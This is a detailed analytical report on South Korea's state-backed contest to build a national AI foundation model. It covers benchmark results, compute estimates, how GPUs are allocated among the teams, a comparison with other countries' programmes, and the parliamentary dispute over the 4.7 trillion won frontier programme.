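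Version 2.0 had scored only 16.9 on AutomationBench. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of that test in the new index, so progress there could directly raise LG's score, though the test counts for only 5 percent of the index. The improvement was very uneven. On Claw-Eval, another test of agent work, LG reported 77.3 for the new model, after earlier reporting 77.7 for the old one.

LG's headline claim was a gain of more than 70 percent across 24 benchmarks. But the 24 benchmark results it published for K-EXAONE 2.0 in the summer averaged 73 out of 100, which can't rise by 70 percent. LG must have used different tests or combined the scores differently, probably in a way that gave a lot of weight to tests on which the old model had done badly. The claim could reflect a big improvement in agent work, but it doesn't mean that the model is 70 percent better in general.

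이 raised further doubts. LG had measured the results itself, hadn't published any scores for Korean, and had compared its model with DeepSeek's light model instead of its best one. LG had also cut the number of supported languages from ten to two and doubled the context window to about 520,000 tokens. The objection about DeepSeek is weaker than it sounds, because V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 were reasonable models to aim for. Artificial Analysis ranked them at the top of the models with published weights in late October.

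Open-weight models were also well behind the frontier. None scored above 46 on the new index, so a Korean model that truly matched them would have at most 79 percent of the October leader's score. That would be a large recovery from 49 percent in August, but it would still leave LG short of the target, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved further ahead.

### How much computing power the teams have

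Each team has about 1,000 B200s for the third round. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with the 16-bit numbers that are common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a team achieves 40 percent of the maximum for 180 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives

$$1{,}000 \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times 180 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations.}$$

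Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a leading model released in 2023, and that Elon Musk's xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, a leading model released in 2025. A Korean team's whole allotment of computing power would thus be somewhat less than was used to train GPT-4, and about one thirty-sixth of what was used to train Grok 4.

The calculation is generous to the Korean teams. Development in the third round lasts five months, not six, and a team can't spend all of it on one training run, because it also needs the chips for experiments and for the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. SK Telecom's figures for A.X K2 allow a check against a real run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each token and each parameter in use. A.X K2 uses 33 billion parameters at a time, and SK Telecom trained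 it on 8.2 trillion tokens before the final stages:

$$6 \times (33 \times 10^{9}) \times (8.2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations.}$$

SK Telecom used 512 B200s for about 70 days. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done 7 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so the company got about 23 percent of the maximum instead of 40 percent. Some of the difference comes from the rule of thumb, which leaves out calculations that the company deliberately repeated to save memory. At the same efficiency, a team with 1,000 chips could do about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 70 days, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

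SK Telecom had collected 16.2 trillion usable tokens of text and other data, but it didn't have the chips or the time to train on all of them. It chose the half that it expected the model to learn most from.

At the August briefing, a ministry official said that renting the chips for six months would cost about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team, 안 reported. Kan and colleagues put the total computing cost of Motif 3, including failed experiments, at about $15 million at current prices. They concluded that training a nearly first-rate open model takes fewer resources than most people think, and that every major country could afford it.

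Motif's result is good evidence for that, but only for reaching 75 percent of the leader's score. Closing the remaining gap may cost far more. The companies ahead of Motif had much bigger budgets, and only a few of them were within five percent of the top score.

### What efficiency can add

More efficient training lets a developer get more out of each chip. Upstage compared the designs of its two model generations in small models with 10 billion parameters. To reach a certain score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the new design needed 210 billion tokens and the old one 671 billion, a reduction of more than two-thirds. The reduction was 44 percent on a test of everyday reasoning. When Upstage measured progress by the model's error in predicting text, the biggest single change to the design cut the tokens needed by only about 17 percent. Results from small models don't always hold in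 a model 25 times the size.

Reusing weights from Solar Open 1 helped less than it first appears. In a trial with 200 billion parameters, the model that started with the old weights reached a given error after 12.6 billion tokens instead of 21.5 billion, which Upstage described as a 1.7-fold gain. But the full training run took about 12 trillion tokens. If the head start stays at 9 billion tokens, it saves less than 0.1% of the run. Upstage found that the advantage was still growing when the trial ended, so the true saving could be higher.

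SK Telecom's A.X K1 and A.X K2 are a more convincing example because both are full-sized models. They use the same number of parameters per token, and A.X K2 was trained on 8.5 trillion tokens, including the final stages, compared with about 10 trillion for A.X K1. A.X K2 still scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some tests. The company credits better data, including more examples of agents performing tasks.

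If a team could get three times as much from each operation in its allotment, which is close to Upstage's best result, its 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations would be worth about 4 × 10²⁵, still only a twelfth of the estimate for Grok 4. The comparison also assumes that its rivals don't become more efficient. Upstage adapted its linear attention from a design by Moonshot AI, and SK Telecom took its method for reading long texts from DeepSeek. Published research lets the Korean teams keep up with such advances but can't put them ahead of the companies that made them.

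Scores don't depend only on computing power, however. By the same rule of thumb, Upstage used about a third less computing power for Solar Open 2 than SK Telecom did for A.X K2, but scored two points higher. K-EXAONE 2.0 was the largest of the four models and came last. On AutomationBench, LG gained almost 58 points in eight weeks without training a new model from scratch. The teams can probably still make large gains this way before January, particularly in agent tasks, but their competitors use the same kind of additional training and have more chips for it.

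### The companies' own chips

SK Telecom can add its own hardware, such as the 1,536 H200s it used for A.X K1. H200s calculate at the same speed as H100s, and the ministry counts two H100s as one B200, so these chips are equivalent to about 768 B200s. Adding them to the state's chips would give SK Telecom less than twice the computing power that the state alone provides. Upstage, a startup, depends far more on borrowed chips.

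Kan and colleagues describe plans for 8.4 gigawatts of data centres in Korea by 2029, of which SK Group, SK Telecom's parent, would build 5 gigawatts. Motif's 768 chips needed less than 2 megawatts, so even a small share of this capacity would let a Korean team attempt much more. But the owners may prefer foreign customers, and Kan and colleagues expect them to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. The state plans to make its next big purchase, 10,000 newer chips, in 2027. The three teams have to submit their models by the end of January.

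## Is a knockout contest a good way to build a national model?

Competition has served the project better than elimination has. The strongest model of the second round came from Motif, a startup that the ministry admitted late and removed six months later. In 2025 the state had so few chips that it made sense to support only a handful of teams. That reason had weakened by the autumn of 2026, when even Bae was questioning the knockout format. Critics of the format have a good case about the chips but overstate the damage to the companies that lost.

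### The case for a contest

Fifteen consortia applied in 2025, ten passed a document check and five made the final selection, according to Kan and colleagues. The ministry could not have supported them all with the 2,000 GPUs in its original plan.

The ministry could have picked one or two winners at the start, but it knew too little to choose well. That summer it rejected Motif, whose model later had the best index score of any Korean entry. In January 2026 LG AI Research came first in every part of the evaluation, and the ministry might have made it the sole winner if it had been choosing then. Seven months later LG had the lowest index score of the four teams and finished third overall. Repeated public comparison let the ministry see this before it had committed most of the chips.

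Ryu also expected rivalry to make the teams work harder. In Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a transcript of the January briefing, he said the goal was to raise Korean companies to a global level "through a fiercely competitive environment". There is little evidence of this in the scores, since Korea gained on the world leader between the two evaluations only because Motif joined.

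Motif is also the best example of a team learning to train large models. In roughly five months, it used 768 GPUs to build Motif 3, which is about 25 times as large as its earlier language model, according to 이 (2026), in *모티프, 엔비디아 투자 받는다…글로벌 AI '톱5' 도전*. iNews24 reported that only 14 people worked directly on the model.

The bigger companies learned less from the contest, because LG, SK Telecom and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared. Still, all five first-round models made Epoch AI's list of notable models. In Weekly Kyunghyang's *‘기술 자립’서 뒤집힌 경쟁판…소버린 AI, 2차전 관건은*, Choi Byoung-ho of Korea University said nobody had expected the project to get that far. His colleague Lee Seong-yeop acknowledged that quickly picking a few promising candidates might have been more efficient. But he thought the project had made companies, universities and the government actually work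 together, which they had rarely done before.

### How many of the chips go to the winners?

The ministry's figures are per team. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported 768 B200s for each of the four teams in the second round, and Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) gives 1,000 for each of the three in the third. The two eventual winners will therefore have received this share of the chips:

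$$\frac{2 \times 768 + 2 \times 1{,}000}{4 \times 768 + 3 \times 1{,}000} = \frac{3{,}536}{6{,}072} \approx 58\%$$

This simple count weights chips equally in both rounds, although the second had six months of development and the third has five. It also leaves out the first round, when LG, Upstage and NC AI had 512 B200s each (or the equivalent in older chips), and the fourth phase, when each winner is due to get 1,000 GPUs. The table shows how much these choices affect the result.

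| What is counted | Winners' share |
|---|---|
| Second and third rounds | 58% |
| The same, weighted by months of development | 57% |
| All three rounds, if LG and Upstage win | 60% |
| All three rounds, if SK Telecom and one other team win | 53% |
| Second and third rounds plus the fourth phase | 69% |

SK Telecom's share is less certain than the others because the 2025 plan kept it from using state GPUs until the second half of 2026. If it did train on its own chips throughout the second round, the winners' share for the second and third rounds would be 52 percent with SK Telecom among them and 67 percent without it.

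In the simple count, the other 42 percent comes to 2,536 chips. Motif had 768 of them, or 13 percent of the total, and used them to make the best Korean model of the round, Motif 3. Anyone can use that model, and the telecoms operator KT already sells access to it. The remaining 29 percent goes to whichever team the ministry eliminates in February. That team will have used its chips to make one of the other three second-round models, whose weights are also public, and the new model it submits in January.

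The winners could have used the 42 percent, though it was not wasted. If the ministry had kept only two teams from January 2026 and given them all the chips, each would have had 3,036 over the two rounds instead of 1,768, or 1.7 times as many. In the third round each would have had 1,500 chips, enough for about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations on the same generous assumptions used earlier for 1,000 chips. That is one twenty-fourth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4. A single team with all 3,000 chips would have reached about a twelfth. Critics are right that the contest spread resources thinly, but there were too few chips to produce a frontier model however they were divided. Choosing only two teams in January would also have left out Motif.

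Letting Motif in also cut the other three teams' potential supply of chips by a quarter. The ministry had said that if it found no fourth team, it would share the spare resources among the other three, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Each would then have had 1,024 chips in the second round instead of 768. But letting Motif in gave the country a model that scored ten points higher than the next best.

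The ministry has changed its reply to the complaint about thin resources. In January Ryu said he wanted as many companies as possible to build up their skills with GPUs, which he called a limited national resource. By August, Money Today reported, the ministry was sceptical of dividing chips among several teams and was considering putting everything into one large model. Building skills across many companies and building one large model are both reasonable aims, but they draw on the same limited supply of chips.

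The GPU shortage also eased during the contest. In December 2025 the state offered researchers and companies outside the contest 2,296 H200s and 2,040 B200s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. Companies would pay 5 to 10 percent of the market price, and universities would pay nothing. The ministry counted two older chips, such as H200s, as one B200, so the offer was worth 3,188 B200s, slightly more than the 3,072 the state gave to all four teams in the second round. Many smaller projects had to share those chips, so they weren't simply available for a fifth team. But the number of teams now depended on the ministry's priorities rather than on a national shortage.

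### Time, duplicated work and pleasing the judges

Critics also complained that the contest was too slow for such a fast-moving field. Seoul Shinmun pointed out that more than a year after choosing five teams, the ministry still hadn't found its final two. By February the contest will have taken about 18 months, from August 2025 to January 2027, but about 16 of those are development time. The three established teams finished their second-round work in June and didn't start the third round until September, partly because Motif was given an extra month. The concentration of chips was slow, since no team gets 1,000 until the last five months.

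The teams also duplicate much of the same work. Each has to clean its own data, test designs on small models and run an expensive first stage of training. The ministry responds that the state buys some data for everyone and that the teams publish their models so others can build on them. Publishing the models helps Korean companies that want to use one more than it helps rivals trying to train one. Published weights don't show which experiments failed, which is often what another developer most wants to know, and a team has little reason to share that with a competitor before an evaluation.

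Some duplication was useful, though. Motif and Upstage beat LG on the index with models less than half the size of LG's. If the state had allocated all its AI chips to one design in January, it might well have chosen the largest.

The deadlines shaped the models too. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, said the company had lacked the time and computing power to do enough reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers use this late stage to make a model more reliable and pleasant to use. Motif then lost the contest on its user marks. Lim has an interest in blaming the deadline, but if he is right, the judges were partly measuring how much a team could finish by July.

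The ministry's principle was "the same period, the same GPUs, the same data", DigitalToday's Son reported in February. Equal terms are a fair answer to complaints about favouritism, but they don't reduce the incentive to prepare for an evaluation instead of for customers. The ministry tried to address that by giving practical use more weight in the second round, but this led to a dispute over scoring and gave companies a reason to collect partnerships and trial projects that would impress a panel. Kan and colleagues thought some of the expert criteria favoured large companies for this reason. They were also puzzled to hear that reviewers worried about Motif's technology going abroad through foreign investors, since the contest required the teams to publish that technology anyway.

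### Did elimination damage the companies?

조 and 민 reported that people considered stigma the contest's biggest problem. They wrote that companies with good technology had been branded as failures and that share prices had plunged. An industry official told The Korea Times of concern from the start that people would take elimination as a sign of weak technology.

The share-price claim rests mainly on Naver. Its shares closed at 238,500 won on 21 January, six days after its disqualification, according to ZDNet Korea. That was 8 percent below the 260,000 won they had reached earlier in the year. The outlet also reported a 19.4 percent fall from the June 2025 peak, but that peak came before the ministry had chosen the teams. Neither figure is adjusted for movements in the wider market.

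Naver's shares can move that much in a day. *'Jensen Huang effect' lasts just one day as Naver shares plunge* (Han, 2026) reports that they rose 9 percent in June 2026 on news of a data-centre partnership with Nvidia, then fell more than 10 percent the next morning. The January fall probably had something to do with the contest, because it began when the result came out, but "plunged" is too strong. Motif has no listed shares, so there is no share price from which to judge how elimination affected it.

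At the time, Choi Seung-ho, an analyst at DS Investment & Securities, expected little effect on Naver's earnings because its AI orders were likely to come more from the Middle East and private companies than from the Korean state. Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said on an earnings call that the company accepted the government's judgement, but "we do not believe the result reflects our technological competitiveness", The Investor reported.

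The ministry soon gave Naver more work. In September it chose a Naver-led consortium over one led by SK Telecom to develop cybersecurity AI, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The state will lend up to 256 B200 GPUs, and Naver plans to add 4,000 of its own, four times as many as the state lends each team in the contest. The consortium will build one model on Naver's HyperCLOVA X and another on LG's EXAONE, so Naver, which the ministry had disqualified, is now working with LG, which survived. Naver also has defence work with Korea Aerospace Industries and Hanwha Systems. In June NVIDIA (2026) announced that Naver would expand its AI data centres, starting with 55 megawatts, whereas Motif's whole cluster used less than two.

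NC AI is a better test than Naver of whether losing carries a stigma, because it is much smaller and finished last on points. In May, NC AI and Hyundai Rotem won a defence research project on AI for machines, and in June the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean hired NC AI to develop a welding model. In July the government chose it to lead a 49.4 billion won project on AI agents. These details come from 남 (2026), in *[비욘드IT] 독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*. The agent project alone is worth more than the roughly 40 billion won it costs to rent one team's chips for the third round, though NC AI will have to share the money with its partners.

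On 28 August the ministry picked Kakao, KT and SK Telecom to lead the three consortia in "AI for everyone", a programme to give the public free chatbots and agents that run on Korean models. It had turned down Kakao and KT when they applied to the contest in 2025. 서 reported that the 2027 budget proposal set aside 250 billion won for the programme.

Motif told iNews24 that Nvidia's venture-capital arm first contacted it in July, after it previewed Motif 3 and before the ministry eliminated the company. The investors carried on after the elimination, and Motif announced in November that Nvidia planned to invest. The deal wasn't yet complete and the companies hadn't disclosed the amount. Motif intends to release Motif 4 in early 2027 and is aiming for the world's top five. Kan and colleagues had feared that Motif might have to leave Korea to find money and chips, but in November it was still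 working from its office in Seoul.

None of this proves that elimination was harmless. Most of these companies had other businesses to fall back on, the reports rely heavily on what the companies said, and nobody knows which potential customers stayed away. Motif's path also has a drawback for the state, because the public may get a less open model from the company than it would have got through the contest. Motif released Motif 3 under a licence that lets anyone use the model commercially for free, so it earns nothing when KT sells access. For Motif 4, it is considering licence fees or a share of the revenue, though it still plans to publish the weights.

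The clearest sign of stigma is that Naver, NC AI and Kakao all turned down the second chance in January, although it came with hundreds of free GPUs. They feared another public defeat, but they also distrusted the rules and saw little to gain, according to an industry source quoted by 민 (2026) in *네이버·카카오 이어 NC도 ‘패자부활전’ 불참… 추가 공모 동력 잃나*. One industry official disagreed, telling The Financial News that even a team that was later eliminated would gain from a rare chance to use so many GPUs. That prediction was right for Motif, which took the offer.

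The ministry tried to limit the harm to companies by keeping scores private. It told reporters in August that it had been cautious because of the "potential direct and indirect harm to companies", according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). This was a poor remedy because everyone already knew who had lost, but outsiders couldn't see that Motif had finished only 3.2 points behind LG until the ministry released its scores. Kim Kyung-man had a better answer in September, when he said that Naver Cloud and NC AI were growing regardless of how they had done in the contest and asked people to support companies that hadn't got the result they wanted.

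### Competing without removing anyone

By the end of September, Bae himself wanted the government to focus less on eliminating teams and more on how to "grow more possibilities", iNews24 reported. Outside specialists had reached similar conclusions weeks earlier. Two days after Motif's elimination, 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, argued that removing any of the four teams would have caused an uproar because the ministry had never decided what kind of project it was running. The columnist, Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University, later told iNews24 that the ministry could prove it was developing an ecosystem only by what happened to the eliminated teams over the next six months. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University said the country should treat the losers' abilities as a national resource, since even the companies ranked third to tenth could use their different strengths to compete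 abroad.

The ministry could have kept Motif without any more chips. Four teams sharing the third round's 3,000 chips would have had 750 each, nearly the same number as in the second. It could also have rented another 1,000 for about 40 billion won, less than 1 percent of the 4.7 trillion won it proposed a few weeks later for the frontier programme. Or it could have given better teams more chips and weaker teams fewer, which would have kept some pressure on the teams without publicly eliminating anyone.

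There is still an argument for ending with two teams, because large training runs need many chips at the same time. If three teams shared the 2,000 GPUs planned for the fourth phase, each would have about 667, fewer than in the second round. If the ministry never turned a team down, it would eventually be supporting many teams that couldn't train a large model. That is a reason to be selective about the largest grants, but the ministry could do that without cutting off all support for the other teams or announcing the losers at a press conference.

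### Did other countries do better?

Japan, India and Switzerland have also paid for language models, and none of them used a knockout contest. Japan funded models through GENIAC, a programme its economy ministry started in 2024, and India did so through its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. In Switzerland, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built a model called Apertus with the national supercomputing centre.

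| Programme | Selection | Computing power | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIAC (Japan) | Fresh applications for each cycle of about six months; 10 projects in the first, 20 in the second, 24 in the third | Subsidies for cloud computing | Many models, a number of them for particular industries; PLaMo-100B, trained from scratch, in 2024 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Selection from proposals in several batches, starting with Sarvam AI in April 2025; 12 developers in all | 4,096 H100s for Sarvam | Sarvam models with 30 and 105 billion parameters in February 2026 |
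| Apertus (Switzerland) | No contest; public institutions built one model together | Up to 4,096 GH200s on a public supercomputer | Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in September 2025 |

Sarvam and the Swiss team each had the kind of concentrated support that critics of the Korean contest wanted. A GH200 calculates at about the same speed as an H100, so by the Korean ministry's conversion each team had the equivalent of 2,048 B200s, or 2.7 times what a Korean team had in the second round. Yet when Artificial Analysis ranked countries by their best models in August 2026, Korea came third, behind the United States and China. No model from the three other countries scored higher than Motif 3.

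Nor does the amount of training explain the Korean lead. The Swiss team trained its larger model on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that takes

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations,}$$

about four times as many as SK Telecom used for the main training of A.X K2.

Comparing the three countries can't show whether eliminating teams helps, because their projects differed in too many other ways. Apertus came out almost a year before Motif 3, a long time in this field, and its developers cared most about openness. They published their code and data recipes as well as the weights, respected website owners' opt-outs from AI training, and covered more than a thousand languages. India wanted models that work well in its own languages, including by voice. Korea started with several large companies that had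 trained language models for years, and it asked them specifically to aim for the world's best scores.

GENIAC shows that a state can compare developers about every six months without a knockout. A Japanese company that misses one cycle can apply for the next, and an unsuccessful application attracts far less attention than losing a national contest. The drawback, which Korea's ministry wanted to avoid, is that a budget spread over 24 projects leaves little for each.

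## What does the frontier programme change for the remaining teams?

The contest's two winners are each due to get 1,000 GPUs for 2027. Whoever builds the frontier model will get at least 10,000, but winning the contest in February doesn't guarantee a part in that work. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are therefore finishing their third-round models without knowing how much a win is worth. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, but by 5 December there was still no sign of the ministry's call for applications to the frontier programme.

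### What the money would buy

In the September budget proposal, the government set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class, a newer generation than the B200. It added 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data and 25 billion won for training specialists, 서 reported. The total is 4.675 trillion won, which some newspapers round up to 4.7 trillion and others shorten to 4.6 trillion.

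The GPUs cost an average of 385 million won each, presumably including servers and networking, compared with 146 million won each for the 10,000 GPUs the state bought in 2025. A Vera Rubin chip is also much faster than a B200, so the frontier developer would have more than ten times the computing power of a contest winner. The difference in data funding is even larger. In 2025 the ministry budgeted 10 billion won for the contest's joint data purchases, one-eightieth of the new sum.

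The state would buy shares in the developer instead of awarding a grant, so that the public can eventually share in any returns, according to The Korea Times. Private investors would have to put in a "corresponding" amount. The Korea Development Bank, a state-owned lender, would review the investment first, and Ryu expects that to take considerable time. He told Ahn that the ministry hadn't decided which companies could lead the work or whether to set up a special purpose company. It also hadn't seriously examined whether to let foreigners invest.

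Ryu thinks it is unrealistic to try to match the richest American companies. He believes Korea could come close to the best Chinese open models with about 5 trillion won from the state and matching private money. He also wants a concrete goal to replace the "vague" 95 percent standard (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). Electronic Times reported a higher aim of overtaking the open models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

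As Ryu describes it, the new programme would have an easier target than the contest. In late October, the best Chinese model had 79 percent of the leader's score on the Intelligence Index. The contest still formally requires 95 percent, and its teams have a tenth as many chips.

### The 16 trillion won figure

Opponents of the programme often describe it as a 16 trillion won undertaking. Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the conservative People Power Party, arrived at that sum by adding 11 trillion won of private investment to about 5 trillion from the state. If every investor pays the same price per share, the state's stake would be

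$$\frac{5}{5 + 11} \approx 31\%.$$

If the state pays 4.7 trillion won for 30 percent of a company, the company's total capital is 4.7 / 0.30, or about 15.7 trillion won.

The ministry hasn't fixed the stake, however, and "corresponding" could also mean an equal amount. Private investors would then contribute 4.7 trillion won, for a total of 9.4 trillion, and the state would own half. Depending on which meaning applies, a team would need investors to supply either 4.7 trillion won or 11 trillion (more than $8 billion). A startup such as Upstage could hardly raise either sum alone and would probably need a large partner.

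Two other figures are easy to confuse with this one. The ministry's proposed AI budget for 2027 was 9.42 trillion won, which 서 put at 57 percent of all government AI spending. That implies a government total of about 16.5 trillion won, most of it unrelated to the frontier programme. In his budget speech on 2 November, President Lee Jae Myung promised 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) for AI and semiconductors together, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*.

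### The plan that Bae dropped

Bae told the National Assembly on 23 October that the ministry had originally considered having the contest's two winners build the frontier model (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). He said the contest gave each company about 1,000 GPUs and the frontier programme would provide more than 10,000, so the ministry expected accusations of favouritism. It decided to choose the developer through a new public call and to buy shares instead of giving a grant.

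In late September, four weeks after the government had described the money as equity, an official still said the contest would turn into the frontier programme. The original plan may explain this.

The original plan to give the frontier programme to the contest's winners had some merit, because they will have passed three evaluations in 18 months, a harder test than most applicants for public money face. But companies decided whether to join the contest when the prize was about 1,000 chips. Some that turned down the extra round in early 2026 might have applied for 10,000. The plan would also have excluded Motif from the frontier programme after its narrow defeat.

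The open call is fairer to those companies but harder on the three remaining teams, which will have to compete again with rivals that lost or never entered.

Equity is also less attractive than a grant of the same size, because the chosen company would have to accept the state as a large shareholder and find private investors to match its investment. In a column on 14 October, *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, 유 (2026) complained that companies still couldn't tell what they would gain from taking part.

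### What the winners can expect

The winners should have their 1,000 GPUs until the end of 2027, according to The Korea Times and 이, although 조 had reported that the support would end in the middle of that year. At the rental price the ministry gave in August, 1,000 B200 GPUs cost about 80 billion won a year. That is less than 2 percent of the frontier budget, so even a modest advantage in the frontier selection could be worth more to a winner than the GPUs.

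The ministry is considering such an advantage but hasn't promised one. Ryu said the two winners could choose between joining the frontier programme and adapting their models for particular industries. The first option seems to mean that they could apply to join, because the ministry has ruled out automatic entry. It plans to use the results of the third evaluation when it selects the frontier developer.

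The team that loses in February could presumably apply as well, as could Motif and Naver, since the ministry intends to open the call to companies outside the contest. Elimination is therefore less damaging than it would have been under the original plan, because the losing team would miss a year of free chips but could still try for the much larger programme.

The two timetables overlap awkwardly. The table follows the schedule that Ryu gave in October, with the March start reported by The Korea Times.

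| Date | The contest | The frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The teams continue developing their models | The ministry invites applications after the budget vote |
| End of January 2027 | Development ends | Selection in progress |
| Mid-February 2027 | The ministry names two winners | Earliest date for choosing the developer |
| March 2027 | The winners receive further support | Development begins |

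Someone in the AI industry who had judged the contest as an expert told 이 that this order was bound to confuse the participants. Teams would have to decide whether to apply, and find investors, during the last weeks of work on their models and before they knew whether they had won the contest.

A late call would ease that problem, because applicants might learn the contest's result before the deadline. But it would leave less time for the bank's review. A February decision already looked optimistic in October. Even if the ministry had published the call the day after the vote, it would have had less than three months to receive applications, judge them and complete a review of a multi-trillion-won investment.

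### Would anyone still use the winners' models?

Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the two programmes can keep separate roles. He told The Korea Times that once a Korean frontier model exists, companies and public bodies will probably prefer it to the contest's models. He wondered whether the state needed to continue the contest just to stick to its policy.

His objection holds only if the frontier programme succeeds and its model is affordable to run. Until both happen, the objection gives users no reason to wait. Development won't begin before March 2027, so the contest's winners should have at least several months without a stronger state-backed Korean rival.

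Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, by contrast, said a model doesn't stop being useful because it ranks lower, and that Korea needs lightweight and industry-specific models as well as frontier ones. Bae has made a similar argument for running both programmes. But the contest hasn't been producing lightweight models. Even the smallest of the three remaining teams' second-round entries, Upstage's, has 250 billion parameters. If the ministry wants the project to supply models that are cheap to run, the third evaluation would have to reward low running costs.

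The stated goals overlap too. Bae told the Assembly in October that the contest should bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. Ryu wants the frontier programme to come close to the best Chinese open models, which are among the strongest of that group. The frontier programme would aim higher, but both would be trying to catch up with some of the same models. This supports Lee's doubts about separate roles more than it supports the ministry's explanation.

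Choi worried most that the state would pay twice for the same data. He also thought it might be faster to upgrade an existing Korean model than to develop a new one. He said that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" and asked the ministry to define the frontier goal and say how long development should take.

Ryu wants the frontier programme to build on the contest's technology and models. The weights of the contest's models are public, so an applicant could continue training one of the models if its licence allows it. But the contest forbids teams to build on another developer's weights. The ministry would have to decide whether that rule applies to the new programme, and after Naver's disqualification it would be wise to decide before anyone applies. If it allows reuse, a contest winner would start with some advantage even without an official incentive, because its engineers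 know their own model best.

### The dispute in the National Assembly

In early July, news reports about the programme described a plan to spend 5 trillion won of extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom, partly on 10,000 GPUs. The ministry replied that the government had finalised nothing (Kim and Han, 2026, *Government: "Talking about 5 trillion in excess tax revenue is premature"*).

In October Park demanded to know who had made the decision and where. Bae answered on 6 October that he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with the budget authorities and the president's office. He added that officials hadn't written minutes for some meetings (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*).

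On 23 October, Park pressed Bae again, asking for the draft budget that the ministry had reportedly sent to the budget authorities on 29 May. Bae said those authorities opposed releasing it because there was no precedent, but that Park's office could inspect it. Ryu says the ministry consulted companies and experts until mid-June, so if the May draft already included the frontier programme, the ministry requested the money before it had finished consulting.

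Park also feared that the company, with 16 trillion won of capital, would give some group a monopoly, and that the government would pressure businesses to supply the private share. Bae said the president hadn't ordered the programme and that the ministry had changed its plan precisely to avoid favouritism.

That didn't satisfy the opposition. On 4 November the People Power Party's members of the budget committee promised deep cuts. They listed the 4.7 trillion won alongside much smaller sums for cooperatives and social enterprises, and called all of it support for particular groups, 송 reported. The charge was premature because the ministry hadn't chosen a developer or published the criteria, but the lack of published criteria also made the charge hard to disprove.

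Five days later Park objected that the government had moved the programme's funding from the general budget to the new Future Response Fund, where a 16 trillion won company could operate without parliamentary control, according to 세계일보's *‘미래기금 여유자금’ 104조 놓고 “빚투” “재정안정화*. The fund collects the unusually high tax revenue from the semiconductor boom, spends part of it and saves the rest. Under the original proposal, the government could have changed each main spending item by up to 30 percent without a vote.

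Some economists criticised the fund for nearly the opposite reason. 임 and 이 (2026) calculated in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다* that the fund would have spent 7.0 trillion won on seven programmes of cash and direct support, such as child allowances, but only 5.4 trillion on four AI programmes. Kim Jung-sik of Yonsei University told them that cash support tends to reduce investment in new industries and technologies.

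### Did the frontier money survive?

The Assembly passed the budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The parties had agreed to keep the fund but cut its spending programmes from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to 박 (2026), *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*.

The Assembly probably kept all or nearly all of the frontier programme's funding, though the ministry's summary doesn't list it separately. The summary gives 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent together, compared with 4.675 trillion for the same purposes in September. If the ministry rounded to the nearest tenth of a trillion, the Assembly cut between 25 and 125 billion won, at most 2.7 percent. If the ministry dropped the later digits instead, there may have been no cut. Newspapers were already using 4.6 trillion for the programme in early October, so the lower figure alone isn't evidence of a cut.

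The ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won and its total budget rose by 81.5 billion won, 세계일보 reported. The cut to the fund came mostly from moving 11 programmes worth 6.9 trillion won to other parts of the budget, according to 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*. Those 임 names concern child benefits, marriage grants, housing and the relocation of public institutions. Moving the 11 programmes would have reduced the fund's original 45.4 trillion won to 38.5 trillion, but the final figure was 39 trillion, so total spending on the fund's other programmes rose slightly.

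The People Power Party had promised to cut the frontier money, but after the vote it celebrated other results: less deficit borrowing, 10 trillion won restored to local governments and lower tuition at private universities (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). If the party had won a large cut to the frontier programme, it probably would have mentioned that too.

The negotiations are hard to trace any further. Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the small Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that disputed items had gone to a small group of lawmakers that kept no transcript, and that the leaders of the two big parties had settled the rest in private.

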